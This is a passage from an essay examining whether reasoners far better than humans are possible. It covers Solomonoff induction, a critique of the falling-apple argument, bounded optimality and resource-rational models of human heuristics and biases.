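In the story the average IQ is 140, and the stars begin to flicker in a pattern aimed at Earth. They deliver one bit a second and stop after about seven weeks, or 4,194,304 bits. Neighbouring groups of 32 bits differ in only about seven places, and the pattern roughly repeats after 16,384 bits, so people work out that it is some kind of picture. They have ten years to think about it before the next one arrives. By then two theories have survived, and the first 128 bits of the new picture are enough to show that the correct one is that the pictures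 show objects in a five-dimensional space. Physicists guess at the laws that move the objects, correct their equations when the third picture comes, and find that the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. The senders turn out to be slow and rather dim aliens who are trying to teach humanity to say "rock", and humanity outwits them before they notice anything wrong.

The reader is meant to see that a fast, clever machine could stand to us as the people in the story stand to the aliens. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

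1. There is a limit to what any reasoner can learn from given evidence, and the Bayesian ideal reaches it.
2. People are far below that limit. Yudkowsky thinks that even Einstein came nowhere near making efficient use of his sensory data.
3. A limit need not lie anywhere near human performance. The power of a supernova is limited too, but a flame-retardant suit won't protect anyone from it.
4. So reasoners far better than people are possible.

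The remark about supernovas answers the objection that machines can't be much better than us because there is a theoretical limit to what they can deduce, but it gives no positive reason to believe that much better reasoners are possible. The only other support is the claim that people are far below the ideal, and all of that distance might be the universal gap, which no physical machine can close.

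The gap between human reasoning and the Bayesian ideal doesn't show whether much better reasoners are possible. Similarly, nobody can run faster than light, and the best sprinters reach about 12 metres a second, some 25 million times slower. We know that much faster runners are possible because cheetahs exist, not because sprinters are so far below the speed of light.

The argument therefore also needs the premise that a physical machine could cover a good part, though not necessarily most, of the distance between people and the ideal. Yudkowsky himself would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its sensory information efficiently. If he is right, the universal gap between physical reasoners and the ideal is enormous, and the question is how much better than people a physical machine could still be.

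The story gives some support to the missing premise. Its scientists have human brains, if unusually good ones, and their main advantage over the aliens is time. They have ten years to study each picture, with most of the world's talent working on it. A machine could have the same advantage. If it thought a thousand times faster than a physicist, it would get through ten years of the physicist's work in less than four days. But the story can't show how much more such a machine would learn from the same data, because Yudkowsky decided what his physicists would find.

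### The ideal predictor

The limit that Yudkowsky has in mind is Solomonoff induction, named after Ray Solomonoff, who introduced it in 1964. It is Bayesian prediction with one particular prior, which Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines using a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. We write all the data as a string of 0s and 1s. Then we imagine feeding the computer a program made of random coin tosses. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x:

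P(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The probability of getting a particular 10-bit program is 1 in 1,024, and that of a particular 20-bit program is about one in a million, so simple explanations start with most of the credence. (The probabilities need a small correction to make them sum to 1.) To predict the next bit, the reasoner drops every program whose output contradicts the data so far and rescales the rest, as any Bayesian would. No machine can do this exactly, because no general method can determine what every program will eventually do.

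A hypothesis's prior determines how much evidence it needs, which can be counted in bits. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds. A hypothesis with a prior of 2^−k starts at odds of roughly 1 to 2^k, so k bits bring it to about even odds. In the first section, each head provided one bit of evidence for the two-headed coin over the fair coin, so with a prior of about 2^−20, the two-headed coin needed 20 heads to become about as probable as the fair one.

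A bit of data often provides much less than a bit of evidence, though. Yudkowsky says that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose a reasoner gives the next bit a probability p of being 1, and every remaining hypothesis makes a definite prediction. A 1 would eliminate a share 1 − p of the probability, and a 0 would eliminate a share p. The expected share is 2p(1 − p), which is one half when p is one half and close to zero when the reasoner is already almost certain what the bit will be.

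How well does the ideal predict? Take a sequence that some program generates without any randomness, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest such program. Let a be the probability that the ideal gives to the bit that actually comes next, which changes from step to step. Multiplying all these probabilities together gives the prior probability of the whole sequence. That can't be less than 2^−K, because the shortest program contributes that much by itself. Taking logarithms, the sum of −ln a over all steps is at most K ln 2. Since (1 − a)² is never more than half of −ln a,

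total squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

If K is 1,000, the total is at most about 347. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that essentially the same limit holds for processes that involve chance. For these processes, the error is the difference between the predicted and true probabilities of the next bit, and the limit applies to the expected total and includes an additive constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a limit twice as large, but only because it counts the error on 0 and the error on 1 separately.

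A total of 347 is small for an unlimited number of predictions. Saying 50% when the outcome is certain adds 0.25 to the total, so the ideal could make about 1,390 predictions that bad, or about 34,700 that were off by ten percentage points. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* makes explicit that, in a world without chance, the number of outright mistakes is also roughly K at most. Whenever the ideal favours the wrong bit, at least half of the remaining probability disappears. After 1,000 such halvings, at most 2^−1000 would be left, which is the true program's share, so there can't be another mistake.

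Even the ideal reasoner needs data, however. A sequence might start with the results of 1,000 coin tosses and then consist of zeros for ever. The shortest program for it will usually be a little over 1,000 bits long, because it has to list the tosses. No reasoner can do better on average than to assign a 50% chance of heads to each toss, which gives a total squared error of 250. Solomonoff induction can't avoid this error either, but its total error is never much higher than it has to be. Hutter (*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, 1999) calls Solomonoff's result the key justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity, and both the length and the low complexity matter.

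This gives the argument's first step a precise meaning but makes the second step harder to check. To measure how far Einstein fell short, someone would have to work out what the ideal would have believed given the same evidence. Nobody can do that, so Yudkowsky's claim about the size of the gap is an opinion. He is very probably right that Einstein fell short, because Einstein needed years to find his theory and the ideal would have needed no time. But that is a shortfall in computation, and it doesn't show how much more the data contained.

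### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky gives an example of what the data might contain. He says that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and be considering it directly by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. It might even guess Einstein's theory from the first frame, if that showed a bent blade of grass.

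A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits for each pixel, holds about 7.4 million bits before compression, so three frames hold about 22 million. A program for the laws of gravity would surely be much shorter than that, though one that predicted the pixels would also have to describe the apple, the camera and the light. But how much the frames reveal about gravity depends on how many of their bits favour one theory of gravity over another.

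The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023), in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, argues that practically none of them do. He concedes that a superintelligence would learn a lot from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between frames, points near its centre move further across the image than points near its edge, and patterns vanish on one side while new ones appear on the other. From this the machine could guess that the apple is a solid three-dimensional object. A third frame shows that it is speeding up. After that the returns diminish quickly, because once the machine knows that the apple is falling with constant acceleration, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing.

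Constant acceleration is consistent with many theories. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything equally, or objects might speed up unless something stops them. The theory that masses attract one another requires an extra, unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Two apples falling side by side appear to move in parallel, not towards each other, which looks like evidence against mutual attraction.

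The apples do attract each other, but far too weakly for a webcam to pick up. titotal makes a slip in his calculation here. For two apples of 0.1 kg that are half a metre apart, the force is

F = G × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

where G is the gravitational constant. Dividing by the mass of an apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared, more than ten times his figure of 2 × 10⁻¹². Left alone in empty space, the apples would therefore collide after about 30 hours, and not after five days as he says. In ten seconds each would move about 13 ångströms (1.3 billionths of a metre), where he has one.

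His argument still holds by a wide margin after the correction. If each pixel covers a millimetre, 13 ångströms is about 1.3 millionths of a pixel's width. Three frames at 30 frames a second span a fifteenth of a second, in which each apple would move about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres, less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. Titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, which is about seven billion times the attraction between the two apples.

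Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, but he had to build an experiment to do it. titotal lists a 160 kg ball, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. Finding the cause of a movement requires excluding everything else that could produce it, and a camera pointed at an orchard doesn't do that.

Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is even harder. Near the Earth's surface, the two differ by about one part in a billion. The evidence that originally separated them came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal says 38), or about a hundredth of a degree. Establishing this took generations of telescope observations. The other classic test, the bending of starlight by 1.75 arcseconds as it passes the Sun, required photographs of an eclipse.

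When two theories predict the same pixels, Bayes' theorem leaves the odds between them unchanged. Suppose the shortest program for general relativity is 100 bits longer than the one for Newton's theory, and that no other program matters. The odds against general relativity then start at 2^100 to 1 and stay there, whether the reasoner sees three frames or three million. Which program is shorter depends partly on the choice of universal computer, since building curved space into the computer's language would shorten the program for general relativity. This choice matters little when there are enough relevant data, but here there are hardly any.

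It matters a lot whether we are asking what a machine would think of or what it would have reason to believe. Solomonoff induction gives some credence to every computable theory before any data arrive, so in that sense it considers general relativity before the first frame. A physical machine might also come up with the theory early by exploring mathematics. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry decades before Einstein used it. What Yudkowsky literally wrote may therefore be true. titotal attacks a stronger claim, that the machine would find Newton's theory highly probable after three frames and Einstein's fairly probable after one frame each of an apple and some grass. He says that this is his interpretation. But the weaker claim does little to support the argument, because thinking of a theory without evidence for it doesn't show that the machine uses evidence efficiently.

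A defender could say that the frames contain subtler clues. Perhaps only some laws of physics allow apples and grass to exist, and a reasoner who simulated every possible universe would notice which ones did. titotal replies that the pictures of an apple and of grass in his post are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A machine that saw them would have to take seriously the possibility that it was looking at a simulation, in which apples can obey any laws the programmer likes. This weakens the defence but doesn't refute it, since the ideal could still find that universes with our laws are more likely to contain such pictures. But the defence relies on simulating every possible universe, so it gives us no reason to think that a physical machine could learn what the ideal could.

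The argument doesn't depend on the apple, which is only an illustration. A better reasoner could have used the observations of Mercury decades before Einstein did. titotal also accepts that an AI with the same information people had, including the experimental results, could have worked out the laws of physics far faster than they did.

### Is the ideal a guide to real minds?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raises a more basic objection in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020). He argues against the view that the Bayesian ideal should shape how we think about reasoners with limited computation, whether people or advanced AI systems. He does not object to Bayesian statistics.

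Ngo starts with Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which consists only of a giant lookup table. Suppose the table contains the best possible response to every sequence of inputs that could arrive in the next million years. Blockhead would behave exactly like an ideal superintelligence throughout, but studying it would teach us very little about intelligence, because it only looks things up. Ngo thinks Solomonoff induction is similar. It runs through every possible universe and crosses off those that don't fit the evidence, and he doubts that this has much to do with thinking, even if thinking with unlimited resources would give the same answers.

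He also describes a conversation in which a literal-minded woman called Alice tries to become more like the ideal. The ideal has already taken account of all its old evidence, so she proposes to stop learning from her own old evidence. It considers every hypothesis, so she wonders whether she should spend time considering hypotheses about evil demons. It has perfectly precise credences, so she wants to calculate hers to more decimal places. It gains nothing by making predictions in advance, so she wonders whether she can stop making them. Her Bayesian friend Bob has to talk her out of each idea. As Staffel's work also suggests, a limited reasoner who copies one feature of the ideal without the rest can end up worse off.

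I think Ngo is right about this, but his point doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument, which uses the ideal as an upper limit, not as a model to copy. A reply to Ngo's post compares Solomonoff induction to the Carnot engine, the theoretical heat engine that no real one can beat. Its equations won't improve a car's mileage, but an engineer should still know about it. An engine that runs between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half of its heat into work, so if it currently manages 25%, its efficiency can at most double.

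Engineers know that the Carnot limit is a fair guide to what is achievable because they have built power stations that reach more than half of it. But nobody knows what fraction of the Bayesian ideal's performance a physical machine could reach on a problem like finding the laws of physics.

Another reader replied with an example from work. Under many layers of old code, a large company's spelling and grammar checker was combining a prior with evidence. Two exponents in the formula had different values, and the reader could think of no good reason for the difference. The company had been testing the program partly on its training data, which hid the problem, and fixing this improved the program quite a bit. This is one person's account of one success. It shows how the ideal can help find a fault in a real system, but not how good such a system could get.

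Ngo's objection has force against the natural candidate for the missing premise, which is that machines can approximate the ideal and that more computation will bring them closer. The blogger donskerclass points out in *some issues with bayesian epistemology* that whether approximation is possible depends on what counts as a reasonable approximation, since by a loose enough standard everybody is already approximately Bayesian.

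Li and Teng (2026), in the preprint *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a fairly strict standard, under which a predictor must be almost as good as the ideal on average across all the environments it might face, weighted by their prior probability. They measure its shortfall in bits of evidence, added up over the whole sequence. If the total shortfall is a thousandth of a bit, the extra squared error is at most about 0.0007 on average.

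In a particular environment it can be far worse. Take the ideal predictor and pick some opening stretch of data that has a prior probability of one in a million. Now sabotage the predictor, so that whenever it sees that opening it says 50% for each of the next 1,000 bits. This costs at most one bit per prediction, or 1,000 bits in all, but only one time in a million, so the average cost is at most a thousandth of a bit. In a world that always begins with that opening, however, the predictor is certain to make 1,000 useless predictions. Li and Teng prove that losses of this kind can grow exponentially with the complexity of the environment. (They used AI tools to draft the proofs and say that they checked them all.)

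We live in one particular world, so a machine could be very close to the ideal on average across possible worlds and still be bad at our physics. It could also be very good at our physics, since the result shows only how badly an approximation might do, and a sensible one might do better. Li and Teng show that giving a neglected family of environments more weight in training improves the guarantee for that family. Closeness to the ideal on average is not enough to establish the missing premise.

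### How close to the limit are people?

Some people argue instead that extra intelligence might bring little benefit beyond some point, because the world is hard to predict and looking further ahead means evaluating a rapidly growing number of possibilities. Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, replies that limits to prediction don't imply that humans are particularly close to them. This is correct, and Yudkowsky makes the same point with the example of a supernova. It leaves open how much a better reasoner could predict despite chaos.

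The existence of a limit also doesn't show that people are far from what is achievable, and the AI researcher François Chollet has claimed that they are already near the optimum. To find out how close they are, we need evidence about particular abilities and particular machines. Sotala looks at research on human expertise, asks how a machine might improve on the way experts simulate events and recognise patterns, and concludes that AI could be substantially better than people even though the limits are real.

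The tasks in the previous section provide some evidence of this kind. A pocket calculator can reach the ideal on the cab problem, and an ordinary computer can run the ideal observer that identifies faint words better than human readers do. Both machines outperform people, so the missing premise is true for these tasks.

These are small problems, though, in which somebody has already listed the possibilities. A faint word has to be one of the words on a list, but nobody can give a physicist a list of all the possible laws of nature. There are about 10^30 different strings of 100 bits, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to test them all. Einstein found general relativity by using shortcuts rather than testing every possible theory, and any physical machine would have to do the same. How much better than Einstein a reasoner could be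 depends on how much better those shortcuts can get.

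## How much of the gap is the price of limited computation?

Shortcuts save time and effort but usually reduce accuracy. Someone who takes good shortcuts may fall short of the Bayesian ideal and still be making the best possible use of their brain. In that case, their errors come from limited computation, and no training could remove them without making something else worse. If their shortcuts are bad, they could do better with the same brain. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what the best use of a limited mind would be, and it took researchers several attempts to define it.

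### From "good enough" to the best program

Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that a sensible way of deciding has to suit both the world and the limits of the mind that uses it. Someone selling a car could estimate the chances of every possible future offer and calculate when to accept. Simon thought it made more sense to set a price and take the first offer that reaches it, which he called satisficing. His work gave rise to the study of bounded rationality, the rationality of people with limited time and powers of calculation. But the advice to satisfice leaves open how high the seller should set the price and whether a quite different method would work better.

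In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a stricter standard, which he called Type II rationality. A Type II reasoner maximises expected utility after allowing for the time and effort that deliberating takes, while a Type I reasoner ignores them. On this view, a chess player with three minutes left should examine whichever lines of play lead to the best move they can find in that time. But working out which lines deserve attention also takes thought, and it is often harder than the original problem, so a player who began by calculating the best way to use the three minutes would run out of time.

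Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), avoid this regress by judging whole programs instead of single decisions. Their standard is bounded optimality:

best program for machine M = the program l, out of all those M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

Here V is the expected value of the outcome when M runs l, averaged over the environments E it might face. The search for the best program has no time limit, because the machine doesn't do the searching. They give the example of a computer with 8 megabytes of memory playing tournament chess. The memory can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. At least one of them must have the best expected results, although nobody knows which. A program that always finds the perfect move but takes 10^50 times too long is not a candidate, since it loses every game on time.

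The best program depends on the demands of the environment as well as on the machine. In one of their examples, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a known deadline of 10 seconds, the machine should run the slowest. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any moment in those 10 seconds, the slowest procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing. Running it alone is then worth 0.21 on average, compared with 0.25 for the 5-second procedure. To a programmer who saw only the uninterrupted runs, choosing the 5-second procedure would look like a mistake.

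Bounded optimality is a definition, and it applies to any machine, including a brain. The claim that people come close to it is a hypothesis about psychology. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, develop this hypothesis under the name of resource rationality. They define the best mind for a given brain in the same way as Russell and Subramanian define the best program. For a single judgement or decision, this becomes

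best heuristic = the h that maximises (expected utility of the result − expected cost of the thinking)

where h ranges over the heuristics that the brain can carry out. The cost covers the time a heuristic takes and the attention and memory it ties up, since a person could have used these for something else. This looks like Good's formula, but Lieder and Griffiths don't suppose that anybody solves it in their head. They think that evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved it already, leaving people with simple rules that they can apply without working out why the rules are good.

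Resource-rational analysis appeals to psychologists because it might predict behaviour in new situations. Ho and Griffiths (2021) point out in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that the work that began with Tversky and Kahneman produced a long list of heuristics and biases, but that it is hard to know in advance which heuristic someone will use. In a resource-rational analysis, researchers start with the problem and with assumptions about what the mind can do and how much time and effort that takes. They then derive the best heuristic and compare it with what people do.

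### How many times should you think?

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) applies this reasoning to thinking that consists of drawing samples. A sample is a single case that someone remembers or imagines. A driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel might imagine several ways the traffic could be, then take whichever route is faster in most of them. Statisticians use computers to do much the same thing, because there are soon too many hypotheses to weigh them all. Just six variables have over three million possible patterns of cause and effect among them.

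Suppose that, given everything the driver knows, there is a 70% chance that the bridge is faster, and that each imagined case favours the bridge with the same probability. The ideal reasoner always takes the bridge and is right 70% of the time. The other 30% is irreducible uncertainty. A driver who imagines one case will take the bridge 70% of the time and the tunnel 30% of the time, and so will be right with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. In general,

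accuracy = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the better option is right and q is the probability that most of the samples favour it. With three samples, q is 0.784 and the driver is right 61% of the time. As the number of samples grows, q approaches 1 and accuracy approaches 70%.

The first sample usually helps the most. If every value of p between 0.5 and 1 is equally likely, as Vul and colleagues assume, then guessing is right 50% of the time, choosing from one sample about 67%, choosing from three samples 70%, and choosing ideally 75%. One sample therefore provides two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing.

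Whether more samples are worth taking depends on how long they take. Suppose someone faces a long series of choices with p = 0.7, gaining a point for each right answer and losing one for each wrong answer. Each sample takes a second, as does acting on the decision. With one sample per choice, they gain 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16 points every two seconds, or 0.08 a second. With three, they gain about 0.23 points every four seconds, or 0.057 a second, so they should take only one. If wrong answers lost no points, they should take no samples, because guessing would earn half a point a second and one sample per choice would earn only 0.29.

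| Time per sample | Time to act | Penalty for errors | Best number of samples | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 second | none | 0 | 50% |
| 1 second | 1 second | 1 point | 1 | 58% |
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 1 point | 17 | 68% |
| 1 millionth of a second | 1 second | 1 point | about 110 | just under 70% |

When acting takes 100 seconds, a few more seconds of thought hardly matter, so it is worth thinking much longer. A machine that samples a million times faster can draw 110 samples in about a ninth of a millisecond and come within a thousandth of a percentage point of the ideal. Every row of the table describes the best program for that machine and environment, so none of the errors come from bad design. The 12-point shortfall in the second row is due entirely to slow hardware, and a faster machine closes nearly all of it.

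This conclusion depends on scoring the person by points per second. If we scored them only on how often they are right, with no time limit, the person in the second row could improve to 61% by drawing two more samples. They would then have a design gap, even though their behaviour is the same.

Some experiments suggest that people do choose in this way. In many of them, one of two responses is correct on, say, 70% of trials. The best policy is to give that response every time, but few participants do. They tend to give each response about as often as it is correct, and so are right about 58% of the time, as they would be if they drew one sample on each trial. They get closer to the best policy when the rewards are larger, which makes sense if they then draw more samples. Vul and colleagues describe another experiment, in which more than 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories.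 The group's average responses closely matched a Bayesian model that weighed every possible rule. Individuals' responses did not match the model, and each person seemed to have picked one or a few rules, with more people picking the more probable ones.

### The Bayesian sampler

A driver only has to choose a route, but psychologists often ask people for a probability. In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) ask how someone should turn a handful of samples into a number. The obvious method, reporting the share of samples in which the event happens, can give answers that are too extreme. Someone who imagines four throws at a coconut and hits it every time would say they were certain to hit it, which four imaginary throws can't justify.

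On their theory, people allow for the smallness of the sample by adding some fictitious cases to each side. If the event happens in S of N samples, the estimate is (S + b)/(N + 2b), where b is the number of fictitious cases in which it happens and also the number in which it doesn't. This is what Bayes' theorem recommends for a certain kind of prior over the unknown probability. When b is 1, for example, the prior treats all probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If p is the probability that the person's own knowledge supports, then

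average estimate = (Np + b) / (N + 2b)

Suppose N is 4 and b is 1. The average estimate is then (0.08 + 1)/6, or 18%, for an event with a true p of 2%, and 82% for one with a true p of 98%. Both averages are closer to 50% than the true probabilities are, which is one form of the conservatism that Edwards found.

The same formula can produce the Linda effect. Checking whether an imagined person is both a bank teller and a feminist takes more work than checking only one of these, so Zhu and colleagues allow that people may draw fewer samples for conjunctions. Suppose someone's knowledge supports a probability of 5% for "bank teller" and 4% for "feminist bank teller". With four samples, the average estimate for "bank teller" is 20%. With only two samples, the average estimate for "feminist bank teller" is 27%. The formula pulls estimates from smaller samples further towards one half, so the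 less probable description gets the higher estimate.

These estimates are incoherent, but Zhu and colleagues argue that they are more accurate than the raw shares. With four samples and all values of p equally likely, the raw share has an expected squared error of about 0.042, and adding one fictitious case to each side cuts it to 0.028. But the adjustment makes estimates of rare events less accurate. When p is 2%, the expected squared error is 0.005 for the raw share and still 0.028 for the adjusted estimate. So the adjustment improves accuracy for someone who has no idea what sort of event they will have to judge next, but reduces it for someone who should know that the event is rare.

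To test the model, Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people for the probability of various kinds of weather on a random day in England, such as "icy", "icy and frosty", or "icy" given that it is frosty. They compared the answers with the predictions of a rival model from Fintan Costello and Paul Watts. In the rival model, people report the raw share of remembered cases but misread each case with probability d, so their average estimate is (1 − 2d)p + d. With d = 1/6, an event with a p of 2% again gets 18%. The two models give the same averages for simple events whenever d = b/(N + 2b), so we can't tell from conservatism whether people are sensibly allowing for small samples or just have bad memories.

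The Bayesian sampler and the noise model do differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of ice given frost. When the researchers fitted the models to each person's average answers, the sampler did best for 40 of the 59 people, the noise model for 18, and the raw share without noise for one. In another experiment with less closely related kinds of weather, the sampler did best for 52 of 84 people. The results were less clear when the researchers fitted individual answers instead of averages. The sampler did better if they assumed that people draw at most 17 samples, but in the second experiment the noise model did better if they assumed that people could draw 24 or more.

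A good fit also wouldn't show that people's estimates are as good as possible. Zhu and colleagues warn against this conclusion and describe a different prior, hardly more difficult to use, that would make the estimates coherent on average. People don't seem to use it. The researchers suggest that this may be because real questions are often ambiguous, which makes it simpler to use the same correction for everything. If they are right, the apparent flaw isn't really one, but their explanation is a conjecture. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to choices, confidence and response times, so there are more ways to prove it wrong.

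### Anchors and disasters

Someone asked when George Washington became president might start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and move forward. The right answer is 1789, but people who reason this way tend to stop too early. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it also happens when an experimenter supplies the starting point.

Lieder, Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman offered a resource-rational account in 2018. They suppose that the mind draws samples by starting at the anchor and making a series of small adjustments. Each adjustment takes time, and later ones achieve less, so stopping early can be right. If the anchor is 16 years off and each adjustment halves the remaining error, the first removes eight years of error, the second four and the third two. If an adjustment is worth making only when it removes at least three years of error, a sensible person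 stops after two and is still four years off. If adjustments are so quick that removing a tenth of a year is worthwhile, the person should make seven and end up only an eighth of a year off.

This account predicts that anchoring should be strongest when people are under pressure to answer quickly and mistakes matter little. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (Wesslen, Markant and colleagues, 2020) summarises an online experiment in which Lieder and his co-authors tested this prediction. Participants estimated when a bus would arrive, under four scenarios with different penalties for time and for errors. The amount of anchoring changed with these penalties. Incentives also reduced anchoring, whether participants generated the anchors or the experimenters provided them, although earlier work had suggested otherwise. This is better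 evidence than a good fit to existing data because the researchers set the penalties themselves.

A similar argument might explain why people worry so much about plane crashes. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that giving too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind may be a rational use of limited time. Suppose a plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in disaster. Someone who imagines ten outcomes in proportion to their probability will miss the disaster 99% of the time, and may go ahead with a plan they ought to reject. They might decide better if they made a point of imagining extreme outcomes, even if they then overestimated how common those outcomes are. The probability they report would be wrong because their mind produces it for use in decisions.

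### Can the theory be wrong?

One worry is that researchers can fit whatever people do by adjusting their assumptions about how demanding thinking is. In the sampling example, drawing three samples for each choice is too many if acting takes one second, but optimal if acting takes between about 3.8 and 7.7 seconds. A researcher who doesn't know how long sampling and acting take could declare almost any amount of thinking optimal.

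Lieder and Griffiths's method seems to invite this, since researchers using it revise their assumptions about the mind when the predictions fail, and then try again. The method does include a stopping rule. Once the available evidence suggests that the assumptions are realistic enough, researchers can stop and conclude that people do substantially worse than the theory predicts. The rule only helps if there is independent evidence about the costs, so experiments that set the costs, like the one about buses, are more informative than those that infer the costs from the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

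In some experiments, the task itself determines how much people lose by taking longer to decide. Participants in one kind watch a cloud of moving dots, decide whether more of them are moving left or right, and try to earn as many points per second as they can. Researchers can calculate how much evidence someone should collect before answering. Lieder and Griffiths report that people collect too much, which counts against the idea that people are hasty but is still a departure from the best policy. Perhaps participants collect more because they hate making mistakes, but critics object to adding a penalty for mistakes to the analysis afterwards.

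Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, made the cost of thinking visible. Their participants saw a map of locations with hidden gains and losses, and had to choose a path through it. They could pay a fee to click on a location and reveal its value. The score for a strategy is

expected reward from the chosen path − fee per click × expected number of clicks

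The researchers had a computer search for a good strategy. The strategy it found was to choose a destination by looking only at the values of the possible end points, and then plan a route there. Demonstrating this strategy to people significantly improved their performance on problems that required planning up to eight steps ahead. So the participants had not been using the best strategy their brains could run, and the design gap on this task was above zero.

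It is less clear how much this tells us about ordinary thinking. Clicking on a map may not be much like thinking, and the game was unusual in that the largest gains and losses tended to be furthest away. People may have brought habits that work well elsewhere. Russell and Subramanian's definition allows for this, because the best program for a lifetime of varied problems need not be the best for any particular one. But the same explanation could be given for every laboratory error, so using it to defend the theory makes the theory harder to test.

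Some errors persist even when better thinking would take little effort and mistakes have real consequences. The students who bet on the longer sequence of dice rolls had real money at stake and could have seen their mistake in a few seconds. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered very large prizes to students in Nairobi for problems that included base rates and anchoring. The students spent longer on the problems, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. If people had been saving effort because the problems didn't matter, the prizes should have helped much more. The results are easier to explain if people didn't know a better method, since spending longer on the one they had wouldn't help much.

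The tendency to match response rates to probabilities raises a similar problem. Someone who has noticed that the left button is right 70% of the time could press it every time. This takes less thought than drawing a new sample on each trial, and it is right more often. Sampling is the best program only if the mind can't use such a simple rule, and people can. Defenders of the theory can say at most that people don't think of the rule, or that sampling is a good general habit they fail to drop when something better is available.

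A model can correctly describe how people think without showing whether they could think better. Costello and Watts's noise model makes many of the same predictions as the Bayesian sampler without assuming that anything is optimal. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei built a simple heuristic model to support their point that individual errors can cancel out in a group. They largely agree with Vul and colleagues about the facts, since both groups think that individuals rely on very few cases. But Mozer and colleagues think that reasoning from two samples differs in kind from Bayesian inference, while Vul and colleagues call it a sensible approximation. To find out whether people could think better, researchers have to compare the human method with the alternatives that the same brain could use.

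### What success would show

Lieder and Griffiths wrote in 2020 that it was too early to know how resource-rational people are. The evidence so far suggests that limited computation accounts for part of the shortfall. People anchor less when errors are penalized more heavily, and they choose better when rewards are larger, as they should if thinking takes time and effort. But limited computation doesn't account for the whole shortfall. The dice bets, the planning lessons and the gynaecologists' training in natural frequencies show that people sometimes miss better methods that are within their reach.

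Even if future experiments fully supported the theory, what they showed would depend on which version they supported. On the strict version, people use the best heuristics their brains can run in their actual environment, and the design gap is close to zero. Lieder and Griffiths also give a weaker version, in which the heuristics are the best ones given what evolution and experience have taught a person about the environment. The gynaecologists might have met this weaker standard before their training, since nobody had shown them the better method and they may have had little reason to look for it. But they were still well below what their brains could do, so the weaker version is compatible with a large design gap.

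Even the strict version of the theory would leave a gap due to hardware, because it treats the speed of human thinking and the effort it takes as fixed, and only concerns how well people think within those limits. A person who draws one sample a second and a machine that draws a million may both be running the best possible program for their hardware. In the example with 70% odds, the person is right 58% of the time and the machine almost 70%. If we proved that the person's program was perfect, we would know that better training couldn't help and that any improvement would have to come from thinking faster or with less effort. On that problem the improvement could never exceed 12 percentage points, because even perfect reasoning would be wrong 30% of the time.

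## Which limits apply to every possible reasoner?

A machine that draws a million samples a second can choose between two routes almost as well as the Bayesian ideal, but there are other problems that no machine could solve, however fast. These limits come from the amount of computation a problem needs, from logic, or from physics. They rest on different assumptions, and a few of the best-known results prove less than people often think.

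### Too many combinations

The most direct way to have coherent credences about 300 yes-or-no questions is to keep a table with a credence for every combination of answers. The table would need 2^300 entries (about 2 × 10^90), or roughly twenty billion for every atom in the observable universe.

Computer scientists avoid the table by using belief networks, which record only how each variable depends on the few that directly influence it. In a medical network, an infection might cause a fever, which might affect how well the patient sleeps. If no variable has more than three direct influences, each needs at most eight numbers, so 2,400 numbers are enough for all 300 variables. But in 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities in belief networks is NP-hard.

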